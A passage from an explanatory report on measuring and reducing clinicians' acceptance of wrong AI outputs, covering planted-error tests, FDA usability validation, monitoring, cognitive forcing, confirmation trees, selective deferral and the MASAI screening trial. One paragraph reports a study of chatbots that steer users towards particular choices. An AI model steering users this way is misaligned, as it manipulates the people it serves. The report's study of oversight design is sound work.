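The hospital can measure how many of the tool's errors its radiologists catch by giving them archived scans with known diagnoses and planting errors in some of the tool's outputs, such as a missing flag on a confirmed bleed. Mistakes the tool made on old scans are better than invented ones, which may be easier to spot. The test also needs plenty of correct outputs, to measure how often radiologists mistake them for errors.

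Test conditions should resemble a normal shift, with the usual number of scans and the usual interruptions. If radiologists have six minutes per scan in the test and four at work, they will probably catch more in the test than they would at work. They may also be more careful during the test because they know someone is watching.

A comparison group should read the same scans without AI. Suppose radiologists with the tool miss 12 of 30 unflagged bleeds. If the comparison group misses nine, most of the missed bleeds were hard to see, and the tool caused at most a few of the misses. If the comparison group misses two, the tool is probably doing considerable harm on those scans.

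Small tests can't establish that misses are rare, even if the radiologists catch every planted error. If the true miss rate is p and the results are independent, the chance of catching all 30 planted errors is (1 − p)³⁰. This equals 5% when p is 9.5%, so a perfect score still allows a true miss rate as high as about 10% at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of planted errors quickly approximates this upper limit.

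| Planted errors, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the radiologists miss three of the 30, their true miss rate could be as high as 24%. Comparing groups takes more data. The hospital would need about 350 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 30% and 40%.

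Repeated results from the same person also provide less information than the same number of results from different people, because some readers tend to miss more errors than others. Suppose ten radiologists each review 30 planted errors, and results from the same radiologist have a correlation of 0.1. The 300 results then provide about as much information as 77 independent ones, since 300/(1 + 29 × 0.1) ≈ 77.

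Testing at a realistic error rate takes many scans. The invented tool misses 50 bleeds per 10,000 scans, so collecting 30 such errors would take 6,000 scans, or 75 shifts of 80 scans each. Planting four errors per shift would reduce this to eight shifts, but people tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are common (the prevalence effect). The hospital could run a small part of the test at the realistic rate to get some idea of the difference. Otherwise, it should treat the measured rate at which people miss the tool's errors as probably too low.

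### Human factors validation of medical devices

Manufacturers of medical devices already test how people use their products. The current US recommendations are in the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, which the agency revised in August 2026. According to the consultancy Research Collective, the revision updated definitions and the advice on documentation but kept the central framework.

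Under this framework, a manufacturer identifies critical tasks, meaning those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. It improves the design through early tests, then runs a validation test of the final version. The 2016 edition explains that participants must represent the real users, perform every critical task and work in realistic conditions. They must not think aloud, because that would change how they behave. Some time should pass between training and testing, since people forget what they have learned. If users make serious errors, the manufacturer can't promise more training without showing that it works.

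The FDA recommended that validation tests include at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. A test with 15 people has a 21% chance of missing a mistake that one user in ten would make, and a 46% chance of missing one that one user in 20 would make. According to slides on the agency's reasoning, published by the National Academies, a study with the statistical power of a clinical trial would need hundreds or thousands of participants. A validation test is therefore good at finding design faults that affect many users, but it can't establish that radiologists rarely miss the tool's errors.

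IEC 62366-1, an international standard that the Johner Institute lists as recognised by FDA, requires a similar process. The manufacturer describes the users and their working environment, identifies scenarios in which a mistake could cause harm, tests and improves the interface, and evaluates the final design in selected scenarios. It defines a use error as something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a result the manufacturer didn't intend or the user didn't expect.

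A radiologist who accepts an AI tool's wrong all-clear may have understood every symbol on the screen and pressed the right buttons, and could therefore pass a test that covered only operating the software. Reading a scan the tool hasn't flagged fits FDA's description of a critical task, but a test of that task can measure whether radiologists catch the tool's errors only if it includes scans on which the tool is wrong.

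FDA asks manufacturers to submit new validation tests for only some changes. At a town hall in July 2026, its staff explained *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), which the agency began applying on 1 August. They gave the example of software that detects lesions in the digestive tract. If the manufacturer improves the detection algorithm but doesn't change the interface, users, uses or labelling, it needs to submit only a conclusion and a short summary. A manufacturer that changes an infusion pump's programming screen from monochrome to a colour touchscreen needs to submit a full report with new validation results.

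This makes sense for mistakes that the interface causes, but people's behaviour can change even if the interface doesn't. The visual search experiment by Matzen and colleagues suggests that a better algorithm could make its remaining errors harder to catch. The guidance covers only what manufacturers submit, so they may still need to run their own tests.

### Monitoring in use

After deployment, the hospital can compare the tool's drafts or flags with the signed reports to see where radiologists disagreed with it. To find out which was right, the hospital needs other evidence, such as a later scan, an operation or a second expert's reading.

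Checking only the disagreements would miss the most dangerous cases. In the workflow with quick readings, radiologists miss 54 bleeds a year. They dismiss a correct flag in 19 cases and agree with a false all-clear in the other 35. Those 35 are among about 8,500 scans that both the tool and the radiologist called clear, so a random audit of 500 would find only about two on average. The hospital could find more by searching for patients who returned with a bleed soon after a clear report.

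Override rates are easy to collect, but they are also easy to misread because a careful team and a careless one can have the same rate. The tool flags 1,490 scans a year, of which 540 show no bleed, so a team that made no mistakes would override 36% of the flags. A team that dismissed 440 of the false flags and 100 real bleeds could also have an override rate of 36%.

A sudden change in the rate is still a good reason to investigate. Gaube and colleagues suggest looking for clusters of overrides along with changes in alert rates, processing times and technical support requests. In their example, senior staff review these weekly or monthly, and after an incident or software update.

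Incident reports can reveal failures that the original hazard analysis overlooked, but they include only errors that someone noticed and chose to report. If reports of missed bleeds rise from four to eight after a training session, patients may be in more danger, or staff may be reporting a larger share of the misses. The hospital can add new kinds of failure to its FMEA without treating the number of reports as an error rate.

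### Test items in live work

Airport security has an established way to measure misses during ordinary work. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. Screeners know that this happens but not when. After they respond, or fail to, the software reveals the fake image and they inspect the real bag. Because the airport knows which X-ray images contain a fake threat, it can calculate how many each screener catches. How informative the result is depends on the image library, because screeners may come to recognise old pictures and real attackers may hide things differently.

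A hospital could test whether radiologists catch the tool's errors by inserting an archived scan on which the tool had missed a confirmed bleed. The hospital should assign the scan to a fictional patient and never alter the tool's output for a real one, because the radiologist might miss the planted error. The software would have to reveal the test when the radiologist signs the report, before anyone else could act on it. Radiologists might recognise a fictional patient by the lack of earlier scans, so the record would have to look realistic.

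A radiologist who works 200 shifts a year and reviews one test scan per shift would review 200 test scans a year. If she caught 85%, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. After one month and 17 test scans, it would be about 17 points, which is too large to judge her individually. For ten radiologists, 2,000 test scans at five minutes each would take about 167 hours a year. The test scans would also make bleeds slightly more common in the queue, which might help radiologists stay alert but would make their results a less accurate guide to how they perform without the tests.

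### Estimating trust during use

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, describe a testbed that tries to detect misplaced trust while someone is using an AI system. It calculates two scores from 0 to 1:

trust gap = estimated human trust − estimated machine trustworthiness

The human score comes mainly from whether the user accepts the system's answers, and partly from the user's ratings. The machine score comes from evidence about the system, such as a detected flaw or a correction. The testbed records over-trust and displays a warning if the human score is higher than the machine score by more than a set threshold, and records under-trust if it is lower by more than that.

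Ding and colleagues tried this with 15 people who used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps. In one session, a researcher introduced a flaw and the machine score fell from 0.73 to 0.49. The human score stayed at 0.88, so the gap rose to 0.38. After the participant rated the flawed answer, the human score fell to 0.65. But the testbed lowers the machine score before the user has seen the answer, so some of the over-trust it records comes only from a delay in the calculation.

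The starting values caused another problem. The machine score began at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general knowledge test, while participants' scores began at 0.66 on average. The testbed therefore recorded under-trust in all 15 sessions before anyone had used the chatbot. The researchers set the strictest threshold for legal work because they considered it the riskiest, but legal work triggered interventions least often.

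Warnings alone left the human score unchanged in 21 of 26 steps with over-trust. Corrections to the chatbot's answers narrowed the gap between the human and machine scores in all six such cases, but this is weak evidence that they improved anyone's judgment, because the testbed raises the machine score whenever a correction occurs.

Ding and colleagues present the study as a demonstration and have not validated the scores. They chose when to introduce flaws and assigned their severity, so the machine score did not measure the chatbot's reliability. A hospital could base the score on real evidence if it knew which outputs were wrong, for example from test scans. But it would then also know how often its radiologists accepted wrong outputs, and the trust gap would at most help explain why.

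## Workflows designed so that errors are caught

A hospital that knows how often its radiologists accept wrong AI outputs can try to lower that rate by changing who judges a case first, who sees the AI's answer, and which cases get a second look. It also needs a benchmark for the result. Researchers call it human augmentation when a person working with AI does better than an unaided person, and synergy when the two together do better than either alone. Synergy is harder to achieve, and the participants in the heart-sound experiment did not achieve it.

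### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. The shortfall came from tasks where the AI was better than people, on which the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. On tasks where people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46.

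In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the reason may simply be that the person usually had the final say. Someone who ignores the AI still scores what they would have scored alone, so when the person is better than the AI, it is harder for the two together to do worse than the better one alone.

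Most of those experiments predate generative AI, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

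Results were better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that other features of those experiments may explain the difference, but it is a reason to test workflows that divide the work.

Medical trials have followed a similar course. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly raise physicians' scores, although GPT-4 alone far outscored them. The margin of error ran from a four-point loss to an eight-point gain. Later trials with GPT-4 were more favourable, though not uniformly. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial with 92 physicians in which GPT-4 raised scores on patient management decisions by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer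 and colleagues, neither a plain diagnosis from GPT-4 (5 points) nor a list of five diagnoses (2.5 points) gave a significant gain over working alone.

All of these trials scored answers to written cases. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports outcomes for 9,691 real patients in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI assistance and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were lower with AI, but not significantly. Any benefit was therefore probably modest on this measure, which would miss better decisions that made no difference within two weeks.

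### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think for themselves before they can accept an AI output. Hospitals used the idea before they had AI, for example in checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", when a team stops to reconsider. Unlike training, cognitive forcing takes effect at the moment of the decision.

| Design | What the person has to do |
|---|---|
| Decide first | Give an answer, then see the AI's and revise if necessary |
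| Wait | Look at the case for 30 seconds before the AI's suggestion appears |
| On demand | Click a button to see the suggestion |
| Partial explanation | Work out the part of the explanation that the AI leaves out |
| Assumptions | Identify what the AI's plan takes for granted |
| What-if | Work out how the result would change if one step of the plan changed |

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the first three designs with 199 online participants. People looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. People using these designs over-relied on the AI less than those who saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. But they still followed some wrong suggestions on meals they would have judged better alone.

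Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking (a trait psychologists call need for cognition) more than people who don't. An employer who introduces these designs may therefore annoy all reviewers while mainly helping those who are already the most careful. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a prediction that professionals in high-stakes work may accept such friction, while ordinary users will usually abandon a system that imposes it.

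Making people work harder isn't always the best way to get them to check an AI's answers. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) gave people partial explanations of an AI's answers to route-finding and proofreading problems. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. The missing part may have made the answers harder to check.

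A reviewer of AI-written text may also need to ask whether the system took the right approach. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing along with the draft. Asking them about the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental effort. Adding a what-if question afterwards was no better and possibly worse. Users thought the what-if question was more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a forcing design by asking people what they like.

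Forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a psychiatric study in which 373 participants judged patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into these judgements, particularly among people low in need for cognition. *AI Watchdog* also tested warnings about chatbots that steer users towards a particular choice. Users followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time without a warning, 53.7% with a timely warning, and 63% when they also had to type a response to the warning. With 30 people per group, the difference between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance, but there is no sign that adding forcing helped. *Who Does What?* notes that some researchers have found that forcing makes automation bias worse.

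These failures may occur because forcing makes people think longer without giving them new evidence. Changing the advice itself may work better in such cases. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged features of the case, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they were without it.

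### Whether the person or the AI goes first

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer should protect people from anchoring on it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026) with 70 US physicians, using the written cases from the trial by Goh and colleagues. One group saw an analysis by a customised GPT-4 before answering. The other answered with conventional resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise. The system also summarised where physician and AI agreed and disagreed, and commented on each diagnosis.

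| Workflow | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both workflows beat conventional resources, but neither beat the AI alone. The three-point difference between the two workflows was not significant, though the trial was designed to detect only differences of about ten points. But physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient most.

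The 75% baseline is the average of the first answers given by the physicians who later saw the AI. Part of their seven-point gain could therefore come from a second look. The same problem affects *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, in which 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases and then reconsidered them with an AI's suggestions. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. Gains that large are unlikely to come from reconsideration alone, but no group reconsidered the cases without AI.

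Seeing the AI's advice first did no harm, but this AI scored higher than the physicians, so anchoring on its advice would raise their average even if they also accepted more of its mistakes. Everett and colleagues did not report how often physicians in each group accepted wrong advice, so the trial doesn't show which order catches more errors. When physicians answered first, the AI's input raised their scores for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

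The AI also anchored on the physicians' initial diagnoses. In a sample of cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's initial suggestions 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% when it hadn't. The suggestions sometimes influenced it even when it was told to disregard them. A physician who starts with a wrong diagnosis might then find it on the AI's list and take this as independent confirmation. The software could prevent this by having the AI answer before it receives the physician's view, and showing that answer only after the physician has committed to a diagnosis.

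### The hybrid confirmation tree

In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge the case without seeing each other's answers, so nobody has to decide whether to take the AI's advice. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without AI advice, and that person's answer is final.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on ten datasets covering skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes, news headlines, fake and genuine reviews, and predictions of rearrest. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with an average of 4.45. It needed a tie-breaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

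The gain comes from the one-third of cases where the first person and the AI disagreed. The table applies the average rates to 1,000 cases.

| Disagreement | Cases | Right with AI advice | Right with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 210 | 71 (34%) | 149 (71%) |
| AI wrong, first person right | 130 | 104 (80%) | 61 (47%) |
| Total | 340 | 175 | 210 |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer. They adopted correct opposing advice only 34% of the time and resisted wrong advice 80% of the time. Tie-breakers sided with a correct AI 71% of the time but rejected a wrong one only 47% of the time. The tree therefore shows 78 right answers gained in the first row and 43 lost in the second. The net gain of 35 (3.5 points) is close to the 4.45 points that Berger and colleagues measured directly.

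The people who rejected 80% of incorrect opposing advice also rejected 66% of correct opposing advice, so the 80% mostly reflects stubbornness rather than error detection. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity to AI errors was about 0.43, and the tie-breakers' was hardly better at 0.48. The tree does better mainly because it adopts the AI's answer more often, and the AI was right in most disagreements.

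The tree does worse when the AI is wrong because people and AI tend to fail on the same cases. A harmless mole that looks like melanoma to the software may also look like melanoma to the tie-breaker. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with AI advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. If everyone behaved the same way with a weaker AI, the tree would be less accurate than ordinary advice once the AI was right less than about 53% of the time.

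A formula shows how much these shared failures matter. If people are right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and all errors are independent, then

accuracy of the tree = pa + p²(1 − a) + (1 − p)ap

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the tie-breaker agrees with them, and where only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees with it. The averages above imply that p was about 0.69 and a was 0.77. If errors were independent, the tree would be right 81% of the time, but it was right about 77% of the time.

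The AI alone was right just as often. Following it in all 340 disagreements would have produced 210 right answers, the same as the tree. On average, the tree did better than ordinary advice but not clearly better than the AI alone. It still has an advantage over always copying the AI, whose accuracy ranged from 52% to 87% across the datasets. An organisation can use the tree without first finding out whether its AI is better than its staff. Berger and colleagues report that the tree narrowed the gap where advised people had done worse than the AI alone, and increased their lead where they had done better.

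The choice of tie-breaker makes a large difference. In five of the datasets, the least accurate third of participants did 17 points better in a tree with a top-third tie-breaker than with AI advice. With a tie-breaker from the bottom third, participants at every level did one to three points worse. A hospital could have junior doctors read cases first and save its senior doctors for disagreements. Judging cases without AI might also help the junior doctors keep their skills.

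Berger and colleagues built the trees afterwards from decisions that people had made separately, so nobody worked as part of one. In practice, a tie-breaker would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, which might make them more careful, while a first reader who knows that someone else will settle disagreements might become less careful. When the first reader and the AI make the same mistake, as they did in roughly one case in ten, the tree accepts it and no second person checks the case.

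### Sending only some cases to a person

The tree requires at least one person for every case. Selective deferral saves more time by letting the AI decide some cases alone and sending the rest to a person. The rule is to send a case to a person when

expected loss from the AI's decision > expected loss from the person's decision + cost of the person's time

In a hypothetical example, a wrong reading of a scan causes an average of $10,000 of harm. A radiologist would be wrong on 4% of such scans and costs $50 per reading, so the expected cost of sending her a scan is 0.04 × $10,000 + $50, or $450. The AI's expected loss is higher than that when its estimated chance of error is above 4.5%, so those scans go to the radiologist and the AI decides the rest. For example, the AI's expected loss is $1,000 on a scan with an estimated error chance of 10%, and $200 on one with an estimate of 2%.

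The rule requires an estimate of the person's error rate on each kind of case, not just their average. If the radiologist is wrong on 12% of the scans that the AI finds difficult, sending her one costs $1,250, and the AI should keep the scan with the 10% estimate. Everett and colleagues cite work by Wilder and colleagues on breast cancer in lymph nodes, in which an AI learned to concentrate on the cases where pathologists were weakest and to defer on others. But people's error rates may change once the rule is in use. In the galaxy experiment, people did worse when the system passed them a skewed set of cases.

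Selective deferral fails when the AI is confidently wrong. Suppose the AI keeps 900 of 1,000 scans because it estimates a 1% chance of error on each. Fifty of them come from a new scanner, and the AI is wrong on 20 of those, or 40%. At the estimated error rate, the expected harm from these 50 scans is $5,000, but the 20 errors cause $200,000. Sending all 50 to the radiologist would have cost $22,500. Lowering the deferral threshold from 4.5% to 2% wouldn't help, because the AI's 1% estimate would still fall below it.

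The hospital therefore needs checks that don't depend on the AI's confidence. It could send every scan from new equipment to a radiologist until someone has tested the AI on that equipment. It could also have a radiologist read a random 5% of the scans the AI kept. In this example that is 45 scans. Two or three of them would come from the new scanner, and the AI would have got about one of the 45 wrong. A single batch of 45 would probably not reveal the pattern, but several might.

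### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial tested a more cautious version of deferral in Swedish breast screening. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and an AI risk score determined whether a second radiologist read it too. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this workflow or to Sweden's standard practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram.

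The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due (or within two years of a woman's last screening). These include cancers that the readers missed. The results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and the workload figure from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

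| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces them. It was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. By this measure, the workflow is about as safe as double reading, or safer, and it requires a little over half the reading.

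The rise in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, while interval cancers fell only from 93 to 82. Even at the most favourable end of the margin of error, there would be only about 33 fewer interval cancers. Most of the roughly 76 additional cancers would therefore probably not have come to light within two years without AI. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and we can't tell from these results how many.

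MASAI is much stronger evidence about a workflow than the experiments with written cases, because it measured what happened to a large number of real patients. But it compared two complete workflows, so it can't separate the effect of choosing which patients get a second reader from the effect of marking suspicious findings. It also didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show synergy.

The main results also don't show how much the radiologists relied on the AI. In the mammography experiment with wrong suggestions, even very experienced radiologists often followed them. The same thing could have happened in MASAI when the AI gave a cancer a low score and left it unmarked, and a single radiologist then read the mammogram with little reason to expect a problem. The 82 interval cancers might include some missed this way, but they might also include some too faint for anyone to see. To tell them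 apart, researchers would need to check which of these cancers other radiologists can see without the AI's scores or marks.
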